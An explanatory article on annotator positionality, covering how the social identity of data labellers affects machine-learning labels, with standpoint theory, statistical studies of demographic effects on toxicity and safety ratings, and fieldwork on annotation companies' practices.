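# Annotator positionality: how the social identity of data labellers is documented, and why it often goes unrecorded

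## Annotators, labels and the meaning of positionality

Annotator positionality is the influence of a person's place in society on how they label data for machine learning. Machine-learning systems learn tasks from examples, and for many tasks a person must judge each example, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether a photograph shows a face, or which of two chatbot answers is better. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, or raters when they give scores. They differ in age, language, religion and politics, and some have been targets of the kind of insult they are paid to label. Such differences change the labels on some tasks, although researchers disagree about how much. Published papers rarely report who the annotators were.

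### From comment to label

Suppose a research team wants software to find toxic comments on a news site. One comment it has found, under an article about weddings, is "These aunties have nothing better to do than judge everyone." The team is the requester, the party that commissions the annotation. It posts this comment and thousands of others on a crowdwork platform, a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific where many people do short tasks for small payments. A company with a longer project might instead hire an outsourcing firm to recruit, train and supervise annotators. Either way, the requester may never speak to an annotator.

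Requesters on crowdsourcing platforms mostly choose annotators by quality scores, such as the share of past tasks that earlier requesters approved. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, compare this to factory piecework, which treated workers as interchangeable parts. They add that annotators who find an item ambiguous tend to guess how the requester would label it, because the requester wrote the list of labels and seems better informed.

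Three annotators label the comment about the aunties, two as "toxic" and one as "not toxic". Standard training methods use one label per comment, so the team takes the majority vote, a step known as aggregation, and publishes the comment in the dataset as "toxic". Anyone who later downloads the dataset cannot tell that one of the three annotators disagreed. Researchers call such labels "ground truth", which *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) defines as the labels that developers assume to be correct when they train and evaluate models.

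The assumption does not always hold. If 60 per cent of the people on the platform would call the comment toxic, the majority of three people drawn at random will label it toxic only about 65 per cent of the time. A bigger panel would find the majority view more reliably, but the published label would still not show that 40 per cent disagreed.

What the team may publish is a figure for inter-annotator agreement across the whole dataset. The simplest version counts pairs: of the three possible pairs of annotators on this comment, one pair agrees. Raw agreement flatters a dataset in which nearly every comment is harmless, since two people ticking "not toxic" without reading would almost always match. Statistics such as Fleiss' kappa therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

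κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between annotators, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Requesters have long read a low value as a sign of careless annotators or a confusing task. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts that reading with a newer "perspectivist" approach, whose followers treat variation among annotators as information worth keeping.

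Munir, Mah and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found a shift from annotators writing labels to annotators checking labels that a model has proposed. People confirm a plausible suggestion more readily than they dispute it, so a minority interpretation is less likely to enter the data.

### Where the idea comes from

The concept of positionality comes from feminist philosophy of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacked the idea that objectivity means seeing everything from nowhere in particular, which she called the "god trick". She also rejected relativism, the view that all positions are equally good, which she saw as another way of being nowhere. She proposed instead that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", because observers who admit where they are looking from can answer for what they report.

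Standpoint theory makes the bolder claim that a subordinate position can give people insight into society that the powerful lack. It began with Marxists, who argued that workers could understand capitalism better than owners could, because workers had direct experience of production and a motive to find out whose interests it served. In 1983 the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock extended the argument to women and the unpaid work of bearing and raising children. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, writing about Black women, added that people in a subordinate position have to learn how the powerful think to get by, so some of them can see a situation from both sides.

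Tanesini's *Standpoint Then and Now* distinguishes two claims about social location. The modest claim is that it affects which evidence a person comes across easily, so every view is partial. The strong claim is that some locations give a less distorted picture than others, and that the less powerful often have the better picture. Limited claims to a better view are hardly controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of car mechanics, who are better placed than car owners to know what is wrong with a car.

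The general form of standpoint theory drew several objections. The philosopher Helen Longino argued that standpoint theorists had no non-circular way of deciding which standpoints to privilege. Others pointed out that women of different races and classes do not share one experience of being women, and Tanesini thinks it is probably false that most women hold any significant beliefs in common because of their social position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feminist philosophers now largely agree that members of a group need not think alike and that no standpoint is automatically authoritative. Some people still have an advantage on some problems, but researchers have to test for it case by case. Haraway had already warned in 1988 that the standpoints of the subjugated are not "innocent" and need the same scrutiny as any other.

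The modest claim is reason enough to record who the annotators were. A requester who wants to give one annotator's reading of the aunties comment more weight than the other two needs the strong claim, and evidence that it holds for this kind of comment.

Qualitative researchers, who work from interviews and observation, customarily write positionality statements, which describe their own backgrounds and how these may have affected a study. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief*, a scholar of Black online spaces describes herself as an educated Black American woman. She says that she seldom joins in the comment sections she studies, but that belonging to the community helped her interpret them.

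*Positionality and Its Problems*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that researchers cannot write credible positionality statements, because the position they are trying to describe also limits how well they can describe it. In *Positionality statements in science*, Karhulahti (2024) defends the statements as useful for various research designs. The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Theory & Psychology* published *The Retreat to Positionality Statements*. Researchers write and sign their own statements, whereas annotators are usually anonymous, and the requester decides whether to ask them anything about themselves.

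### How it reached machine learning

Deley, Moss and colleagues (2020) taught a tutorial on positionality at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They argued that machine-learning systems have positionality too, which developers build in through their choices of categories and data. Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021) brought Haraway's god trick into language processing in *Disembodied Machine Learning*. They objected that developers label subjectivity in data "bias" and try to remove it, as though this would leave a neutral position.

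*Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) defines annotator positionality as "how annotator social identity shapes their understanding of the world". The paper, by researchers at Google and its sister company Jigsaw, is a short survey of the ethics of crowdsourced annotation. Most of the same team repeated the wording in *CrowdWorkSheets* the following year.

Under this definition, positionality affects how annotators understand an item, and a label shows only part of that understanding. Two annotators may understand a comment differently and still give it the same label, for instance when it contains an obvious slur, so matching labels do not prove that annotators share a position. The definition is also narrow, since social identity is the only cause it mentions. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) also includes lived experience, cultural norms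 and personal history, and stresses that which of these matters depends on the item being labelled. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the word to language models, while denying that models are people.

### Demographics, error, bias and expertise

A recruitment form might record that the dissenting annotator is a 34-year-old British woman with a degree. These demographic attributes only partly represent her positionality. They leave out her upbringing in a family where everyone complained fondly about the aunties, and they cannot show whether she had that in mind when she read the comment.

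Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested how much the second gap matters. They recruited 104 annotators, half of them screened for direct experience of migration, of belonging to a minority religion, or of being in a gender or sexual minority, and gave them ambiguous posts on the matching theme. Before labelling, 60 of the annotators had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience of the theme and received a written summary of what they had said. The other 44 labelled the posts without this step. On a five-point scale of harm, the annotators who had talked first gave an average rating of 3.12, against 2.78 for the rest. The screening on its own made no detectable difference to the harm ratings. Munir and colleagues conclude that positionality behaves like a state that a task can activate or leave inactive. The study was small, and they had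 written the posts to divide readers by background. They also concede that the conversation may have hinted at the answers they wanted, although agreement was lower among the annotators who had talked, and a shared hint would not be expected to lower it.

The dissenter might also have clicked the wrong box by mistake, and the label would look the same. One check that Fleisig and colleagues recommend is to mix in control items on which no reasonable person could disagree. An annotator who gets those right and still dissents about the aunties probably means it. But background can cause errors too. Díaz and colleagues cite a finding that medical experts were more likely than laypeople to mark a sentence as stating a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true.

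The word "bias" causes more confusion because it has two meanings here. In statistics, it means deviation from a standard. If the standard is the average of the three answers, the dissenter is the most biased annotator. In everyday use, bias means prejudice, and Fleisig and colleagues argue that developers shift from the first meaning to the second. An annotator who knows the community in question may be far from the average because the average is wrong. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that bias has to be measured against a standard, which people who use the word often leave unstated.

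The dissenter's familiarity with aunties is a kind of expertise, and Denton and colleagues think requesters should treat lived experience as expertise where it bears on the task. They cite a study of Twitter images posted by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community knew the local language and context. *CrowdWorkSheets* adds that these annotators' labels differed significantly from those of trained graduate students in social work. Such knowledge does not always follow demographic lines. Another study in the survey had feminist and antiracist activists label hate speech, and census categories do not record activism. Positionality is also broader than expertise, since it includes loyalties and sensitivities that do not make an annotator more likely to be right.

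### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

How far annotators' social identity should affect their labels depends on what the requester asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own judgement, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a belief set out in the requester's guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

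To illustrate the difference, they split 60 annotators at random into three groups and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
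| Control | Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group agreed 73.9 per cent of the time, but its kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67 per cent agreement. Detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal, whereas the short definition did not. The control group disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, whose members had been giving their personal feelings.

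In descriptive annotation, the annotators are in effect answering a survey, so what the data mean depends partly on their backgrounds. A requester has to decide whose views the dataset should represent and then find enough of those people, which is expensive. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected ratings from 641 annotators but could cover only 15 texts. Disagreement between annotators may be what the requester wants to record, and a majority vote discards it.

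Under prescriptive annotation, disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines, and the annotator's identity should matter less. The identity of the guidelines' writer matters more, because that person chose the belief that annotators must apply. The annotator's position still has some effect, because no guidelines cover every case and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive annotation. Later readers can rarely find the gaps in the guidelines, because annotators do not usually record which guideline they used for each item, according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024).

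Röttger and colleagues say that most datasets in language processing have followed neither approach. If the team with the wedding comments asked only "Is this comment toxic?", its setup was close to the control condition. The label "toxic" might then reflect two people's feelings about aunties or their guesses at an unwritten rule, and the team could not tell which.

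## How much annotators' backgrounds change their labels

Annotators from different demographic groups give slightly different labels on average, but labels vary widely within each group. On most tasks researchers have measured, recorded attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity account for less than a tenth of the variation in labels. The choice of annotators can still change which label a team publishes, because a majority vote exaggerates small differences between groups, and groups that agree on average may disagree about particular items.

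### Comparing groups of annotators

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who belong to a group judge comments about it differently. They had three pools of American raters rate the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. The team had picked two thirds of the comments because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. An outside company recruited the raters, who were aged 18 to 35, and kept those who did best on a 50-question screening test. Each comment received five ratings from each pool, or 382,500 in all.

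The pools differed very little on average. A control rater's odds of calling a comment toxic (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 0.957 times an LGBTQ rater's. If LGBTQ raters split evenly on a comment, about 49 per cent of control raters would call it toxic. For control raters compared with African American raters, the ratio was 0.986, which chance could explain. The widest gap was on threats, where control raters' odds of seeing one were 0.714 times those of African American raters.

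On about 12 per cent of comments, however, the average toxicity rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The two groups' ratings were higher than the control pool's about as often as they were lower, so these gaps largely cancelled out in the overall averages. Of the comments with large gaps between the African American and control pools, the control pool judged 7.2 per cent toxic and the African American pool 4.5 per cent. Goyal and colleagues also found that 71 per cent of the large-gap comments mentioned one of the two groups, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched exactly. They conclude that raters from these groups are critical for understanding such comments.

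Chance would produce some of these gaps between any two pools of raters. If ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two sets of five raters from the same population would differ by a point or more on over a tenth of comments. Raters probably varied less than that on the mildest comments, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the gaps. The 71 per cent is only slightly higher than the share of all comments that mentioned one of the groups, which was about 67 per cent. The screening test may have hidden some real variation by removing people who disagreed with the reference answers, although the team left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test.

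In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, a broader study published a year later, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 1,484 people through Prolific in samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from four tasks: rating how offensive Reddit comments are, rating how polite emails are, rewriting emails to be more polite, and answering reading-comprehension questions.

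On the offensiveness task, 262 people rated about 50 comments each on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian annotators of the same gender, age band and education, Black annotators gave ratings 0.18 points higher and White annotators gave ratings 0.10 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did, while men's and women's ratings did not differ detectably. On the politeness task, which had 506 annotators, people with a college degree rated the same emails 0.15 points less polite than people who had finished only high school.

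Annotators' backgrounds also correlated with their accuracy on a reading-comprehension task, where questions had right answers. Pei and Jurgens asked 459 people to highlight the answer to each question in a passage, then scored each response from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer. Annotators with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than those with a high school education. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators scored 0.09 lower and Hispanic annotators 0.15 lower. Pei and Jurgens connect these gaps with unequal schooling in the United States, though they could not test the cause with their survey. They also checked 50 imperfectly scored questions by hand and found eight where the annotators had the correct answer and the reference was wrong.

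### A rating as a sum of effects

In 2026 Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the offensiveness analysis with one change, and all the significant demographic differences disappeared. The reason lies in the statistical model behind such studies, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item effect + group effect + individual effect + noise

The item effect is how far a comment scores above or below the average comment, regardless of who rates it. The group effect is a shift that annotators with the same background share. The individual effect is how much stricter or more lenient one person usually is than the rest of the group, and noise is everything else, including misclicks. Suppose the overall average is 2.1 on a five-point scale. The comment about the aunties might add 0.5 and the dissenting annotator's group 0.2, while her leniency subtracts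 0.6 and noise another 0.2, so she rates the comment 2.

Pei and Jurgens's model included effects for items and groups but not for individual annotators. A strict annotator tends to be strict in all 50 of their ratings, but a model without individual effects counts those ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence about the annotator's group. When Maurer and colleagues added individual effects, the estimated difference between Black and Asian annotators barely changed, from 0.183 to 0.187 points, but its standard error, which measures uncertainty, rose from 0.045 to 0.160. If the two groups did not really differ, samples of this size would still show a gap that large about 24 per cent of the time. For this comparison, the 13,036 ratings carried only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

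The groups may still differ after the correction. Given that standard error, the data are compatible with anything from Asian annotators rating 0.13 points higher than Black annotators to Black annotators rating 0.50 points higher. Half a point would matter on a five-point scale, and 262 people are too few to rule it out. Pei and Jurgens used the same kind of model for politeness and reading comprehension, so those results are probably also less certain than they look. It was common to leave out individual effects, and Maurer and colleagues list three earlier regression studies of annotators' characteristics that did so.

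### The share of variance due to group

A significance test asks whether a difference exists at all. To describe how much it matters, researchers often use its share of the variance. Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. If the effects in the model are independent of one another, their variances add up to the total, and the group's share is:

share due to group = group variance / (item variance + group variance + individual variance + noise variance)

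Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated this share for ten annotation tasks, counting all the recorded traits of the annotators together. The results ran from 0.5 to 10.6 per cent. Hu and Collier did not separate individual differences from noise, but they report that adding individual effects left their estimates of the traits' influence very similar, which fits what Maurer and colleagues later found. Six of the ten tasks show the range:

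| Task | Annotators' recorded traits | Differences between texts | Individual differences and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Irony, with annotators in five countries | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Social bias in online posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Toxicity, with attitudes and behaviour also recorded | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
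| Acceptability of actions, with volunteers in 87 countries | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

The highest figure comes from a dataset that also records annotators' attitudes and habits, so demographic attributes alone would explain at most that much, and probably less. When Hu and Collier applied a similar analysis to how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, the recorded traits, again including attitudes and behaviour, explained 72 per cent of the variance. American voters are unusually predictable, and Hu and Collier suggest that judging whether a tweet is hateful leaves more room for personal interpretation.

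The share of label variance explained by annotators' groups depends on the items as well as the people. In a dataset that mixes harmless remarks with obvious slurs, labels vary widely between items, which lowers the group's share even if the groups differ by just as much on every comment. A requester therefore cannot assume that a share measured on one dataset applies to another.

Other studies also find modest effects. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed labels of sexism on English and Spanish tweets, with six annotators per tweet. Using a model that included individual effects, they attributed about 8 per cent of the variation in labels to demographics. They dropped 69 of the 725 annotators, whose backgrounds were too rare to analyse, so the figure does not cover the smallest groups. *Examining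 the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, demographic attributes do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are.

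### From groups to individuals

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of white annotators, who may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, although a particular white annotator may not be.

Annotators with similar backgrounds can still disagree often. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) asked three annotators whether machine-written texts about New Zealand's ethnic groups showed positive, negative or neutral regard for the people described. All three were men between 20 and 40 with at least a master's degree and some knowledge of language models, yet they all agreed on only 96 of 285 texts. One of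 them was Māori, which may explain some of the disagreement, but three annotators are too few to show how much.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether annotators' backgrounds help predict their labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators. They began with a neural network that had a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they built a version that grouped annotators at random. If real group membership added information, the version with real groups should have predicted labels best.

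The predictions for women scored 62.23 out of a possible 100 without group layers, 62.25 with layers for real groups and 62.41 with layers for random groups. The differences between the three versions were not statistically significant for any group.

Demographic information could not easily improve the network's predictions, because the training data already included an average of about 17 labels from each person. The network could learn from those labels how strict the person was, regardless of how much of the strictness came from the person's group. The results therefore show that group membership adds little once a developer has a sample of someone's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues say their findings do not refute the usefulness of demographic attributes, and note that they tested only one attribute at a time. They also cite a study by Biester and colleagues that found no significant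 differences between annotators of different genders on four tasks.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 language model to predict individual ratings, giving it different information about the annotators. They used 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions. Adding an arbitrary ID number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID brought no substantial further gain. For annotators new to the model, where demographics had a better chance of being useful, the attributes made almost no difference.

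For familiar annotators, the attributes had helped mainly by identifying individuals rather than through demographics. Most of the gain came from people with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education. Their description worked like an ID number, which let the model use their ratings of other texts. The attributes gave no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

Results differ between prediction studies. In a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, demographic attributes improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues cite this study and suggest that the datasets or model design may explain the conflict. All the annotators in *Beyond Demographics* were in the United States, so its results may not hold for comparisons between countries. A model's failure to learn a pattern is also weak evidence that no pattern exists. If group membership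 accounts for 2 or 3 per cent of the variance, even a model that used it perfectly would predict only slightly better.

### How a small share can change a label

An effect that barely helps to predict individuals can still alter a dataset. Suppose that equal numbers of annotators come from two groups, and that 60 per cent of the first group would call the comment about the aunties toxic, against 40 per cent of the second. Count "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. The overall mean is 0.5, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's mean lies 0.1 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The group's share is:

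0.01 / 0.25 = 4 per cent

Someone who knew only an annotator's group could guess the label correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin.

Now suppose that the requester recruits three annotators from one group and publishes the majority label. If each annotator says "toxic" with probability p, the majority says "toxic" when all three do or when exactly two do:

probability of a "toxic" majority = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

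Suppose each annotator in one group has a 60 per cent chance of labelling an item "toxic", and each annotator in a second group has a 40 per cent chance. If three annotators from the same group label the item independently and the majority label is published, that label will be "toxic" 64.8 per cent of the time for the first group (0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648) and 35.2 per cent for the second (0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352). Majority voting widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to almost 30. With 25 annotators on each panel, the figures would be about 85 and 15 per cent.

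The two sides of the dispute measure different things, so both can be right. Orlikowski and colleagues measure how well annotators' group membership predicts their individual labels, and a 4 per cent share means it predicts them badly. Other researchers compare pools of annotators to see whether recruiting different people would produce a different dataset, and it often would.

Two panels of three annotators would publish different labels 54 per cent of the time if they came from different groups, and 46 per cent of the time, by chance alone, if they came from the same group. With panels of 25, the figures are 74 and 26 per cent. Adding annotators reduces disagreement due to chance but does not remove the difference between the groups. A requester who recruits more people from one group will therefore get a more repeatable label, but it will still reflect that group's judgement.

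A share of the variance can also miss a group difference completely. If the proportions were reversed on a second comment, so that 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second called it toxic, each group would say "toxic" half the time across the two comments. The group effect and its share of the variance would both be zero, yet panels from the two groups would tend to publish opposite labels on each comment.

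To capture this, the model needs an interaction term between group and item, which lets a group be stricter than others about some comments and more lenient about others. Hu and Collier's regressions had no such term, so any variation of this kind was counted as individual differences and noise. Interactions would produce gaps like those Goyal and colleagues found, which ran in both directions and cancelled out, although chance would produce some of them too.

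### Groups that differ on particular items

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built DIVE, a dataset better suited to finding such differences. They recruited 637 raters through Prolific, in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. One group, for example, was Black women aged 18 to 27. The raters saw AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them and judged how harmful they found each one. DIVE has 1,000 images, with about 32 ratings per image.

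The average differences were again small. Rastogi and colleagues report them as the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another, so 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest, 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, which was the largest difference between ethnic groups. In the example of the aunties, 0.57 would mean that one group says "toxic" 57 per cent of the time and the other 43 per cent, and group membership would explain about 2 per cent of the variance. When the raters estimated how harmful other people would find the images, the probability for Black raters compared with White raters fell to 0.53.

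Combinations of attributes sometimes mattered more than single ones. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12 and raters aged 18 to 27 scored 1.04, but Black raters in that age range scored 1.39. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the results for all Black raters, Black raters aged 18 to 27 and Black raters aged 28 to 43 remained significant.

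Rastogi and colleagues then simulated an ordinary safety check, in which about five people rate an image and the team averages their scores. For each group, they drew five ratings from its members and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. They counted the images that, in at least half of the draws, the group's panel judged unsafe and the other panel judged safe. Among 450 images about hate or stereotypes, panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that the other panels passed, or about 5 to 6 per cent. Panels of White raters passed 17 that panels of everyone else flagged.

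The percentages would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the team had favoured images that divided trained safety raters. Those trained raters also rated as safe many biased images that the 637 raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues could not tell whether the trained raters' training or their backgrounds explained this difference, because they had no demographic information about them.

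Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language. Their model accounted for differences between individual annotators and between comments, and let the influence of each attribute depend on the comment's wording and the annotator's other attributes. In POPQUORN, no demographic attribute had a clear effect by itself, but hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In a dataset of hate speech, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. An analysis of age alone would have averaged these opposite effects together.

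Maurer and colleagues' method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real differences. Hindu annotators in the hate speech dataset seemed to react differently to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. When the researchers inspected the data, they found that this apparent effect of religion came from who had rated which items. More Hindu annotators had happened to receive such comments and had tended to rate them as not hateful.

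They suggest that requesters spend their budgets unevenly, so that comments containing slurs against women, for instance, get labels from many women of different backgrounds. But this plan requires the effects of annotators' backgrounds to hold for other annotators too, and many do not. Maurer and colleagues took a dataset with 4,309 annotators from several countries and randomly split the annotators into two halves with similar demographics. Both halves had labelled the same comments under the same guidelines, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. In the first half, for example, Egyptian and American annotators responded differently to abusive words, but the second half showed no detectable difference.

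## What demographic categories leave out

Recorded attributes may explain little of the variation in labels because annotators' backgrounds matter little, or because the attributes measure those backgrounds badly. The variance that Hu and Collier left to individual differences and noise includes the effects of temperament and misclicks, but also those of any experiences or beliefs that went unrecorded. Influences that every annotator on a project shares, such as the client's instructions, do not appear as differences between annotators.

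### Experience and commitments

The activists who labelled hate speech for Waseem's 2016 study might match other annotators in age, ethnicity and education but have very different commitments. The annotators with local knowledge in the Chicago study might likewise have the same demographic profile as neighbours who had never met anyone in a gang. Patton and colleagues, who ran that study, call these annotators "domain experts" in the paper title that Denton and colleagues cite.

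Calling such knowledge expertise implies that these annotators are right more often, which a difference in labels cannot establish. Local knowledge plainly helps with some questions about the Chicago posts that a researcher could check, such as whether a nickname belongs to a dead friend or a rival. Whether the comment about the aunties is toxic has no checkable answer, so a requester who prefers annotators with aunties of their own is choosing whose judgement should count.

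Requesters may also overlook workers' expertise. According to *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of requesters' practices, they hold naive or unchallenged ideas about workers' identities and abilities, and rely on improvised qualification tests that disregard what workers know. If outsiders wrote the reference answers, such a test could reject the worker who understands a post best.

Even recruitment filters for relevant experience can miss it. In their experiment on migration, religion and gender, Munir and colleagues used filters to recruit 52 annotators without direct experience of the theme they would label. Seven of them then reported such experience, including five of the 12 in the religion group and two of the 12 in the gender and sexuality group. The religion filter screened only for membership of a minority faith, whereas the later question covered any direct personal experience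 of the topic.

Munir and colleagues also had annotators explain each label in writing. They compared explanations from 24 annotators recruited as lacking the relevant experience. Those who had first talked to the chatbot about their lives drew on their own experience about 38 percentage points more often than those who had not. This was often a kind of experience that the recruitment filter had not covered. For instance, someone recruited for never having migrated might judge a post about migrant housing by what it was like to grow up poor. The chatbot had steered people towards seven such subjects, including language, class and disability, so some annotators may simply have repeated a subject it had raised.

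### Who decides what a label means

An annotator's own judgement has less influence when someone higher up decides what the labels mean. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied how this happens, drawing on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies in 2019. Both companies practised impact sourcing, which means hiring people from poor or vulnerable groups to do outsourced work at low prices. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from slums and very poor neighbourhoods, on the Argentine minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East and were paid by the picture. The researchers watched people work and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger annotation companies in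 Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a computer vision company in Berlin.

In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled selfies, family groups and other personal photos for a local company's facial recognition model. The company instructed them to draw a box around each face, label it male or female, put it in an age band and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, although nearly all the company's workers came from there.

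The interviewer asked Ali, who managed the project, how anyone could tell from a photograph whether a woman was over 65. He zoomed in on the area around her eyes and said that everything was clear. None of the annotators had come to him with a question. The company's founder said that they would ask the client when in doubt, and that "we usually obey everything that they say".

Later users would learn from a table of the annotators' ages, genders and nationalities that refugees from the Middle East had labelled these faces. They might then look for a Middle Eastern view of ethnicity in the data, even though the categories came from a Bulgarian company.

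In Buenos Aires, Miceli and colleagues observed annotators working for a client that had given them no categories. The client, a large corporation, was trying out several annotation companies and asked each to count and classify the vehicles in camera footage from a petrol station. The team settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. The quality analyst said they tried "to guess what the client would value the most". Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled feeling sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

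Miceli and colleagues see in this deference what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as natural. At the Argentine company, an annotator with a question went to a reviewer, who could pass it on to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client. Nobody recorded who made each decision or why. Miceli and colleagues want dataset documentation to state whose product the labels serve, who devised the categories, who resolved disagreements and who decided whether a label was correct.

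Managers also removed differences between annotators before anyone could measure them. On a third project, the Sofia company marked damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. Annotators whose labels were visibly inconsistent had to come to the office for "alignment meetings", which the founder said were aimed at "the standardization of everyone's understanding". A researcher who later tested such a dataset for demographic effects might find none, and could not tell whether the annotators had agreed from the start.

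The fieldwork does not show how much the instructions changed the labels, because the team had no labels that the same annotators had produced without instructions. Many annotators in Sofia gave simplified answers because their English was limited, so Ali's colleagues may have had doubts that they could not easily express. The team chose impact-sourcing companies partly because it expected tensions over power to be more prominent there, but the managers at larger companies described similar layers of control. In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues also found that counting and measuring the work at two outsourcing centres in India helped clients assert authority over it.

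### Judgement in the gaps

A later study at first seems to point the other way. In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected and labelled images for computer vision. Many of the images concerned identity, for example through demographic categories or items of clothing. Clients expected quick, objective work, but the workers' own positions influenced which images they collected and how they labelled them. When clients' instructions did not explicitly address positionality, the results included social biases the clients had not intended.

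Both findings can be true, because no set of instructions covers every case. If a client asks for photographs of people in formal dress, workers in Lagos and Stockholm could both follow the instruction exactly and send back pictures of very different clothes. If the client was thinking of dark suits, its reviewers may reject many of the pictures from Lagos as mistakes, and the published dataset will reflect the client's idea of formality. If the reviewers don't notice the difference, the dataset will reflect the workers' ideas. A table of the workers' ages and genders would show neither outcome.

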